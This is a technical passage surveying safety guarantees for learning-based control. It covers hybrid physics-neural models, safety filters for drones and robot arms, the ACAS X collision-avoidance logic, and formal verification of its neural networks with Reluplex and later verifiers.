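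The right structure also helps outside the training range. One of the Silverbox test signals grows steadily until it exceeds every amplitude in the training data. In *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026), most of the neural model's error on this signal occurred beyond that range. A black-box network had similar errors there, while the cubic polynomial extrapolated better.

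It can be hard to tell when a system has left the training range. Schoukens and Ljung fitted a model of a similar oscillator to one recording and tested it on two others, whose inputs had almost the same maximum amplitude and the same mix of frequencies as the training input. One of these inputs still drove the oscillator into positions and speeds that the training recording did not contain, and the model's errors there were much larger. Engineers therefore have to check the range of the system's states as well as its inputs.

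A model's accuracy also depends on the kind of prediction it makes. On Cascaded Tanks, Schoukens and Ljung report that a black-box Gaussian process had an error of 0.057 per cent when it predicted one step ahead from fresh measurements. When it simulated the whole test from the pump voltage alone, its error was 4.62 per cent, about 80 times as large. A safety argument that relies on predictions several seconds ahead depends on simulation accuracy.

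*Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (Busetto, Cereda and colleagues, 2025) provides 75,000 samples from a real drone weighing less than 50 grams and scores predictions over one step and over many. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) lists the benchmark's reference models, which include a physical model, a hybrid and two black-box networks. The test flights follow a different kind of path from the training flights, so the benchmark should test generalization better than a random split of one recording would.

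### When the correction takes over the physics

A learned correction can represent part of the force that the physical model should represent. Suppose the true force is 2x, the physical model is θ·x with θ unknown, and a network adds its own function of x. The data fit equally well if θ = 2 and the network outputs zero, or if θ = 1 and the network outputs x. These two models differ only outside the range of the data. If the recordings cover x from −1 to 1 and the network's output stays constant beyond that range, the second model predicts a force of 4 at x = 3, where the true force is 6.

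Several groups address this by restricting the network. *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022) penalises any part of the network's output that the physical model could have produced, and *Unifying Model-Based and Neural Network Feedforward* (2022) shows that such a penalty leaves a single best value for each physical coefficient. *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning* (2024) requires networks that cannot imitate the physical model at all. With such a network, the best fit has a correction of zero if the physical model is correct. But this requirement is hard to meet with ordinary neural networks, which can imitate almost any function.

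In Neural Lander, Shi and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by measuring the mass and the thrust before they trained the network. However, thrust per squared motor speed varies with motor speed, and they used its value at 2,000 revolutions per minute. The network therefore learned the error in the thrust model along with the ground effect. Learning both improves the predictions, but new propellers could make the correction wrong even if the air behaved as before.

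Terms that look physical can also absorb errors from elsewhere in a model. Schoukens and Ljung report that a simple physical model of the Cascaded Tanks benchmark had an error of 5.93 per cent on the test data. Adding two terms for flow losses reduced the error to below 2 per cent, a far larger reduction than such losses could explain. The terms were compensating for other faults in the model, so an engineer would be wrong to read their coefficients as real losses.

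### Constants that data cannot separate

Some physical constants remain unknown however much data engineers collect. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of an electric motor with applied voltage u and speed ω. Let R be the resistance of its winding, k the strength of its magnetic coupling, b its friction and J its inertia. Without an external load, its speed follows

dω/dt = −((b + k²/R)/J)·ω + (k/(R·J))·u.

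Recordings of voltage and speed determine the two factors in front of ω and u, but not the motor's four constants. A second motor with half the resistance and twice the inertia and friction would have the same factors. Its speed would respond identically to the voltage, so the difference does not matter for speed control. But the second motor would draw twice the current, (u − k·ω)/R, and its winding would produce twice the heat. An engineer who wanted a guarantee against overheating would have to measure the resistance separately.

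### Confidence bounds around the wrong model

A wrong model form can make confidence bounds too narrow, as Schoellig and colleagues showed with the car on bumpy ground. With a spring, the estimate also depends on how far the experiment moves it. Suppose its force is x + x³, an engineer fits a straight line through zero, and the recorded positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope converges to

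1 + E[x⁴]/E[x²] = 1.6,

where E stands for the average over the data. As the data accumulate, the confidence interval shrinks around 1.6. If the engineer repeats the experiment with positions between −2 and 2, the slope converges to 3.4, far outside the first interval. At x = 2 the first model predicts a force of 3.2, and the real force is 10.

Schoukens and Ljung think reliable bounds are very hard to calculate when errors in the model's form outweigh the noise. They advise engineers to repeat the experiment with different inputs of the kind the system will receive, and to compare the spread of the results with the calculated bound. In the spring example, the larger movements would have exposed the error immediately, but the check can only find errors that appear with the inputs engineers thought to try.

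### What the known equations guarantee

Both drone proofs use the physical model to derive a limit on the position error from a limit on the force error. The model's equations add the unknown force to the rotors' force, so the controller can cancel it, and they show how strongly feedback resists whatever remains. The theorem for Neural Lander would hold even without a network. L_a would then be zero, and ε, the limit on the force error, would be the largest force the air can exert. The network reduces ε, but only data support that reduction.

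Suppose the air never pushes with more than 3 newtons, K is 6 newtons for each metre per second of error, Λ is 2 per second, and L_a·ρ is small enough to ignore. Without a network, the position error shrinks to at most 3/(2·6) = 0.25 metres. A network whose prediction is always within 0.5 newtons of the true force reduces this limit to about 0.04 metres. But if the network predicts 3 newtons when the air pushes with 3 newtons in the opposite direction, the force error is 6 newtons and the limit rises to 0.5 metres.

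A better physical model can also reduce ε by leaving the network less to learn. The guarantee reflects this gain in accuracy only if someone can prove a bound on the remaining error.

Calculating the drone's position from the forces on it depends on the equations having the right form. O'Connell and colleagues measured a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds from computing and communication, and the drone also needs time to tilt before it can push sideways. Their equations include neither delay. A learned force that depends only on the drone's present motion cannot exactly reproduce the effect of a late command, so the delays remain unmodelled dynamics even with the learned correction.

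A designer can limit the harm from a bad prediction by capping the network's output. With a cap of 1 newton in the example above, the force error is at most 4 newtons and the position error shrinks to at most 0.33 metres, even if the network is completely wrong. These limits still depend on the designer's assumption that the air pushes with at most 3 newtons, which a stronger wind could exceed. The cap also prevents the network from fully cancelling forces above 1 newton, so when the air pushes with 3 newtons, the feedback must resist at least 2.

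## Safety filters around a learning controller

Designers can leave the learned part unrestricted and check the actions it leads to against a separate model, instead of capping a network's output. Only the separate model has to be trustworthy, because it provides safety while the learned model provides performance.

### Two models in one controller

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, applies only the first input of the plan, and plans again from the new state. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, gave such a planner two models. The real system obeys

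x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + g(x(t), u(t)),

where the designers know A and B but not g. They assume that g always lies in a bounded set W. The hand-specified model treats g as a disturbance that can take any value in W. The learned model replaces g with an estimate from data.

The planner looks for the inputs with the lowest cost according to the learned model. It considers only inputs that keep the hand-specified model within its limits for every disturbance in W. The learned model therefore affects the planner's choice among the allowed inputs, but not which inputs are allowed.

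Suppose a cart's position x must stay at or below 1 and follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + g, where the disturbance g is between −0.1 and 0.1. The cart is at 0.5 and its target is 0.9. To allow for the worst disturbance, the planner accepts only inputs up to 0.4. If the learned model wrongly predicts g = −0.5, the planner would choose an input of 0.9 without this constraint, sending the cart to about 1.4. The constraint limits the input to 0.4, so the cart moves to a position between 0.8 and 1. With a correct prediction of g = 0.1, the planner would choose 0.3 and reach the target.

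Later steps of the plan need wider margins because errors accumulate. The planner assumes that feedback will correct part of each error. If feedback removes half the accumulated error at every step, the cart needs margins of 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2. Without feedback, the margin would reach 1 after ten steps.

The plan must also end in a set of states where a simple fixed controller can keep the system within its limits forever, whatever disturbance in W occurs. One safe plan then guarantees another at the next step, because the planner can drop the first input of the old plan and add one step of the fixed controller at the end, and the margins leave enough room for whatever effect g had in the meantime. This argument does not use the learned model, so the limits hold however bad the model is. Performance does depend on the model, and a bad one can keep the cart away from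 its target indefinitely. The theorem about settling near a target requires the learned correction to be small.

In one experiment, Aswani and colleagues deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned a wrong model, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. A good learned model can improve performance considerably. In a room on the Berkeley campus, the controller used up to 30 per cent less energy for heating and cooling than the existing thermostat on warm days, and up to 70 per cent less on cooler days.

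The guarantee fails if W is too small. If g is actually 0.3, an input of 0.4 takes the cart from 0.5 to 1.2. The planner may then find no allowed plan, and the theorem does not cover what happens next. For a simulated jet engine compressor, Aswani and colleagues derived W from the known equations and added a "subjectively-chosen" margin. They also suggest setting W from the errors left over after fitting a model to data, but those errors represent only the conditions in which engineers collected the data.

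*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) makes the safety check a separate component that works with any learning controller. The filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed input and ends in a known safe set. If there is none, it changes the input as little as necessary to make such a plan possible.

### Safety as a game against the disturbance

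*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) argues that a model fixed in advance restricts what the system can explore and may still fail to keep it safe. The paper's safety filter can learn the error bound from data. The filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating the states from which a controller can still avoid failure.

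The designer specifies a function l(x) that is negative wherever the system has failed. The calculation treats control as a game in which the controller tries to keep l high and an imaginary opponent chooses disturbances from a set D(x) to lower it. The value V(x) is the lowest level l reaches from state x when both sides play as well as possible. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can avoid failure forever against any disturbance in D. The filter allows any action while V is positive and imposes the best defensive action when V reaches zero.

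For example, suppose a drone's full thrust gives it a net upward acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and disturbances can take away up to 1.5. If the drone is falling at 2 metres per second, it needs

2²/(2·(5 − 1.5)) ≈ 0.57 metres

to stop. Below that height V is negative, although the drone has not yet hit anything. With a disturbance bound of 3, it would need a full metre.

Fisac and colleagues tested the filter on drones flying up and down in a room with a limit of 2.8 metres. The model had two state variables, height and vertical speed, and they measured its constants by running the motors with the drone on a scale. In the first test, the learning controller started in mid-air with all its gains at zero, so the drone fell. The filter, using a hand-specified bound of ±1.5 metres per second squared, applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor.

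The filter kept intervening over the next few seconds. This slowed the learning, because the learning controller got little information about the effect of its own commands. The drone never crashed. It managed to climb after about 40 seconds, and after a minute it was roughly following its intended path.

### Checking the bound in flight

In the second test, the filter learned the bound during the flight. It subtracted the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration and fitted a Gaussian process to the differences. The set D(x) was the 95 per cent interval at each state. That probability applies to each state separately, so the chance that the interval is wrong somewhere is higher than 5 per cent.

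Solving the game again with new data can take seconds or minutes. In the meantime, the filter uses each new measurement to recalculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within D. If the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the filter takes over even if V is still positive. Suppose D at some state is the interval from −0.98 to 0.98, based on a prediction of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If new measurements move the prediction to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability drops from 95 to 64 per cent.

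The first learned bound used only ten seconds of data and made the safe set too large. The drone then measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, and the filter repeatedly stopped it from flying low. With twenty seconds of data, the filter calculated a more accurate safe set, which was smaller than the ten-second one but larger than the original, and the drone resumed its path.

For the third test, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter drone and a fixed bound of ±2 metres per second squared, which amply covered the model's errors in still air. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan on the floor. The drone had to use more of its thrust to stay level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. The drone hit the ground several times without the online check, but with it the filter detected the discrepancy and kept the drone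 out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

The drone's check guaranteed only that V would not fall at the present moment, with at least the threshold probability. A stronger version of the check would guarantee safety for all time with a chosen probability. It requires D to be correct only along one contour of V between the drone and failure. But existing numerical methods can calculate that probability for only about 25 points at once, often too few for a useful estimate.

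The defensive action also comes from the model that the data have just contradicted. It steers the drone away from the floor and ceiling, which was the right response to a fan on the floor but could be wrong if the disturbance were strongest in the middle of the room. A sudden gust could also push the drone into the floor before the filter had enough measurements to react.

### Filters learned from images

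Solving the game on a grid of states is practical for only about six state variables, according to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. It also requires a definition of failure and equations for the system, and nobody has good equations for how sweets spill from an open bag, for example. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead learned the whole filter from images.

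One neural network, the encoder, compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the present one and the robot's action. (Robotics researchers call this pair a world model.) People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to tell them apart. The safety value then satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)]},

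where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. The first term covers failure now and the second covers failure later. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds an approximate solution by practising inside the world model's predictions, so this step needs no further spills.

This equation no longer includes the opponent. E is an average over the next states that the world model predicts, and no set D accounts for errors in those predictions.

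Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. They chose 250 starting states from which an exact controller can guarantee safety. The controller learned from images avoided the obstacle from 240 of them. One trained with the true position and equations managed 246, so learning V caused a few failures even without a learned world model. They then used the filter to protect controllers trained for other tasks:

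| Task | Runs | Failures without filter | Failures with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm lifts a block from between two others without toppling them | 50 | 18 | 10 |
| Real arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, trained on unsafe grasps | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Real arm lifts the same bag, trained on safe grasps | 15 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four remaining spills in the second task were single sweets, but with only 15 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the spill rate with the filter is about 8 to 55 per cent. In the third task, the filter did not interfere with a good controller.

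To test the filter outside its training data, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause a spill. The filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the prediction network had learned only how Skittles bags move.

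Missing data can make a learned filter too cautious or too confident. When Nakamura and colleagues omitted right turns from the car's training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error. Its world model had no data on a car entering one of two forbidden regions, and predicted that a car entering that region would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on that prediction would treat the region as harmless.

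### What the learned guarantee covers

Nakamura and colleagues state that even with an exact solution for V, any assurance would reach no further than the recordings from which the world model and the classifier learned. Their actual filter has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and V can combine. Aswani and colleagues' guarantee could also fail, but engineers could at least compare a measured error with W.

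Seo and colleagues try to make the filter avoid situations where the world model's predictions are unreliable. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure for the filter to avoid. They set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates it on recordings held back from training. This guarantees that disagreement on transitions like those in the recordings stays below the threshold with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

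This limits false alarms but not the probability of missing a new hazard. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy the same guarantee and never raise an alarm. The evidence that the method detects new hazards comes from experiments, including one where a person steered a robot arm in a game of Jenga. The networks learn from the same recordings, so they can agree on a wrong prediction.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the world model's predictions with what happens, much like the check on Fisac and colleagues' drone. The filter adjusts an uncertainty set to the observed errors, then uses the lowest value of V in that set. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also adds robustness to the latent state. In one test with incomplete observations, the unfiltered robot failed 56 per cent of the time. An ordinary latent filter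 reduced the failures, and the robust one reduced them further.

These methods still depend on what the sensors capture and what the encoder retains. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied cooking tasks in which an ordinary camera cannot show the temperature. Methods that included thermal or touch sensing made a robot arm safer but also more cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can only distinguish what the encoder keeps. If a hot pan and a cold pan produce the same latent state, the filter can be safe only by blocking actions that would be harmless with the cold pan.

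Some learned filters come with a numerical bound on the risk. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the dynamics and a barrier function h, which is negative in unsafe states. Their theorem limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within K steps, provided that at every step

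E[h(next state)] ≥ κ·h(present state),

where κ is between 0 and 1, and that h does not vary too much at random. Suppose h starts close to 1, κ is 1, and each step adds Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 100 steps, an earlier theorem that uses only the range of h gives a bound of about 22 per cent, and the new one can give less than 0.1 per cent.

This is a big improvement in the mathematics, but the condition on h has to hold in the real system. The algorithm enforces it in the learned model, and if that model is wrong enough, it can satisfy the condition when the real system does not. Kaypak and colleagues tested their method only in simulation.

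### The cost of caution

A filter can make a robot safer by preventing it from doing its job. In the block-lifting task, Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 28 to 22 per cent, but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4 to 70 per cent.

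Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the performance that a reinforcement learner eventually reaches. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Any policy that always stays in this set passes through the filter unchanged, so the learner can still find the best safe policy. Every other policy becomes safe once filtered, so it cannot earn more reward than the best safe policy.

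The theorem requires that a perfect filter exists, training starts inside the safe set, the dynamics do not change, and rewards are bounded. The same filter must stay in place after training, because the learner may have come to rely on its corrections. The benchmark is the best policy that never fails, which may earn less than a riskier one. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes.

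Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters in two tasks with a simulated car, using five training runs for each method. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked whether a backup controller could then bring the car safely to a stop, and it had no safety violations. The other relied on a learned V and had some violations, but fewer than occurred with two methods that had no filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward in the end as those trained without one. In one task, the first filter also made learning faster, probably because the car spent less time on unsafe actions. But the test environment was also a simulation, so the filter could predict the car's motion without the model mismatch that a real car would introduce.

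This is consistent with Saligrama's result on the overheating machine, where the controller did not know whether the machine was worn, because Oh and colleagues assume that the filter already matches the machine. If the filter's uncertainty set is wider than necessary, the filter can block safe actions that the best policy needs, and the theorem does not bound the lost reward.

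## Aircraft collision avoidance: a written model compressed into neural networks

Airliners already carry something like a safety filter. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) stays silent until another aircraft comes too close, then tells the pilots to climb or descend. Its logic is a large set of hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines to predict how closely they will pass. It assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds with a quarter-g acceleration, and picks the direction that gives more separation.

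Pilots do not always respond in this way. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The other aircraft was also descending, following its own TCAS advisory, and the two collided. Reversing the second aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later changed the rules to handle that case. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began developing a successor, ACAS X, whose logic is calculated by computer.

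### From rules to a decision process

The designers of ACAS X wrote down a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities and costs. A state describes the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the model can have up to ten million states. The actions are to issue an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or to issue none. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of each next state. It assigns a large cost to a near mid-air collision, a small cost to an advisory, and an extra cost to reversing or strengthening an advisory.

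A computer then uses dynamic programming to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every state. It starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the penalties are known, and works backwards. At each earlier step, an action's expected penalty is its own penalty plus the average expected penalty of the states it may lead to, and the computer records the action with the lowest total. In the 2012 version, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state once a second and looks up the advisory in the table.

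The costs determine how readily the system alerts. Suppose a collision costs 10,000, an advisory costs 10, and only one decision remains. The advisory is then worth giving if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 0.001.

The assumed pilot matters just as much, because the table, like an LQG controller, is optimal only for the model behind it. In a simplified model where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the best policy never alerts in the last five seconds, because the advice would come too late. But if one pilot in ten responds fast enough to avoid a collision that otherwise has a probability of 30 per cent, an alert lowers that probability by three percentage points, which is 30 times the threshold. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that logic optimised for a perfectly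 predictable pilot can become less safe when real pilots respond differently, and they model a range of possible responses instead.

| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| States, advisories and equations of motion | Hand-specified |
| Probabilities of manoeuvres and pilot responses | Written into the model by the designers, with pilot delays meant to cover the variation seen in real flights |
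| Costs | Hand-specified, with the logic tuned after each round of simulation |
| Table of advisories | Calculated from the parts above |
| Encounter models used for testing | Estimated from radar tracks |
| Neural networks for the unmanned version | Learned from the table |

### Tests with encounters drawn from radar data

Near mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from recorded flights. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore fitted a statistical model, called an encounter model, to a large amount of US radar data. The model generates artificial encounters that resemble those in real airspace, and engineers simulate each one with and without a collision-avoidance system.

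The ACAS X team also tested the system by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts, simulating particular procedures with added pilot and controller errors, and running stress tests based on flights from before TCAS was introduced.

In the simulations, a near mid-air collision was about 9.0 per cent as likely with TCAS as with no system, and 4.8 per cent as likely with ACAS X. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that ACAS X reduced the risk by 47 per cent compared with TCAS. ACAS X also issued 56 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically, and 78 per cent fewer when they were passing 1,000 feet apart.

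For aircraft approaching parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The designers had not included parallel approaches in the decision process, so the optimisation treated two aircraft flying side by side as a threat. The tests exposed this gap because their encounters did not come from the design model.

The tests were not fully independent of the design, though. The team adjusted the logic over six rounds of simulation and checked each round against the same four sources, so the final figures may somewhat overstate the system's performance. An encounter model also describes only how aircraft flew when the radar recorded them. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, which would be a distribution shift from the recorded traffic. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts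 computing centre, mentions billions of simulated flight hours, but these cannot correct an outdated encounter model.

### Safe regions proved under a simpler model

Simulation also leaves out most possible encounters. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), wrote a second, simpler model and proved which advisories are safe in it. They define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In their model, neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and the other aircraft, the intruder, keeps a constant vertical speed. The pilot follows each advisory within a stated delay and with at least a stated acceleration.

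Suppose the intruder is level and the pilot is told to climb at a rate of at least c. If the aircraft's vertical speed is v and it accelerates upwards at a or more, its lowest possible height gain after t seconds is

v·t + ½·a·t² until it reaches the rate c, and c·t − (c − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

The advisory is safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this lowest path. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera, a program for proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

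For example, let both aircraft be level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.55 seconds, so the aircraft must start at least

500 + 800·5.55 ≈ 4,940 feet

apart. If the pilot first flies level for five seconds, the distance rises to about 8,940 feet.

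Jeannin and colleagues compared these regions with the advisories in the ACAS X table. Their first comparison covered only head-on encounters and pilots who respond immediately. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to a later table with 648 billion points. The ranges below come from its 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

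| Comparison | Points checked | Advisory fails, but another would pass | No advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: first advisory must be safe by itself | 4,461,600 | 32,782 | 11,524 |
| 2016: first advisory must be safe by itself | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| 2016: a later advisory may correct it | 648 billion | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

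ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if necessary, to avoid disturbing pilots, so the fifteen billion failures include advisories that could be corrected later. When the comparison allows for a later correction, the failures with a safe alternative fall to between 0.005 and 0.14 per cent of the points. The comparison counts a very unusual encounter as heavily as a common one, so these percentages are not collision probabilities. Some of the failing advisories are also safe, because the proved conditions are stricter than necessary.

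Some of the disagreements did reveal bad advice. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher, descending at 25 feet per second and 20 seconds away. At these rates, the climbing aircraft would pass 560 feet above the intruder. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains only about 68 feet, while the intruder descends to 100 feet above the aircraft's starting height. They pass about 32 feet apart vertically, unless a later advisory changes their paths. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

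Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a test of the table and not a verification, because in flight ACAS X interpolates between the table's points and works from imperfect measurements. Both models are also hand-specified, so the comparison would miss an encounter that both leave out, though their different simplifications help to expose errors. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later used hybrid games, which describe opposing players, for further proofs about the system.

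### The table becomes 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers.

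Unusually for learned models, these networks are trained to imitate the solution of a hand-specified model instead of recordings of real flights. Developers can therefore check the networks' advisories against the table. But the networks also produce advisories for the infinitely many inputs between the table's points. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong advisory for an untested input.

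### How Reluplex proves a property

Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which computes max(0, x), as in Neural Lander's network. If engineers knew whether each unit's input was positive or negative, they could treat the network as a linear function and check it with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative inputs, or about 10⁹⁰.

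Reluplex avoids trying most of them. To prove a property, it searches for an input that violates it. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate numbers, finds values that satisfy the linear equations, and then repairs the units whose two numbers do not match. Consider a network with two units,

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every number at zero and raises y to 0.5. To match, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5, then that unit's input, and then x. It lowers the second unit's input to −0.5, which leaves that unit's output at zero. These values satisfy all the constraints, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

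If a unit still needs correcting after five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem in two, one part for each case of that unit. It also narrows the range of values each number can take. If x is between 0.2 and 1, for example, the second unit's input is always negative, so its output is always zero and Reluplex can ignore it. In the ACAS Xu tests, Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the units. If every part ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property, so the property is proved.

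Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
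| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

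The two properties failed for different reasons. The 35 networks that sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score strongly tended to repeat their previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable, so the property was too strict. The violation after "weak left" was a real fault, because the network's output for that input disagreed with the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Verification alone cannot distinguish a faulty network from an overly strict property, so someone has to decide what the network ought to do.

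Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but state that their method does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, but its running times are now out of date. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 combinations of network and property and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

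The best tools now calculate bounds on what a network can output. For the two-unit network above, let x be between −1 and 1. Each unit's output is then between 0 and 1, so a crude calculation allows y to be as large as 2. But a straight line above each ReLU gives a tighter limit:

max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, which is the exact bound. In larger networks the bounds are looser, so the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation for each. Graphics processors can work on many parts at once. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, uses this approach and settled 2,575 problems in the main part.

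The contest's networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. But a network's size is a poor guide to what a proof covers. For the largest network, an image classifier, the properties to be checked concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. Another benchmark checks text classifiers for chatbots, but each has only about 4,000 parameters and receives its input from a larger language model that the proof doesn't cover.

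Verifiers can also be wrong. Under the stricter scoring rule, three of the seven tools gave 62 incorrect or unsupported answers. Of these, 55 came from a tool that searches by sampling and does not guarantee its positive results. The organisers also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. They eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Work on Reluplex also continues, with *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapting the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

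### From a network property to a safe aircraft

A proof about one advisory does not establish that a sequence of advisories avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy that property. But an aircraft that followed those advisories immediately, turning at three degrees per second each way, would keep flying almost straight at the intruder.

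To prove that the closed loop is safe, engineers must combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move after each advisory. Katz and colleagues left this step to future work, so their evidence covers only the networks' inputs and outputs. Jeannin and colleagues analysed motion over time, but for the vertical system's table, not the networks. Katz and colleagues cite initial results for the unmanned version in which the networks needed far less memory without compromising safety. Such results can support a claim about the closed loop, but not one that covers every encounter.

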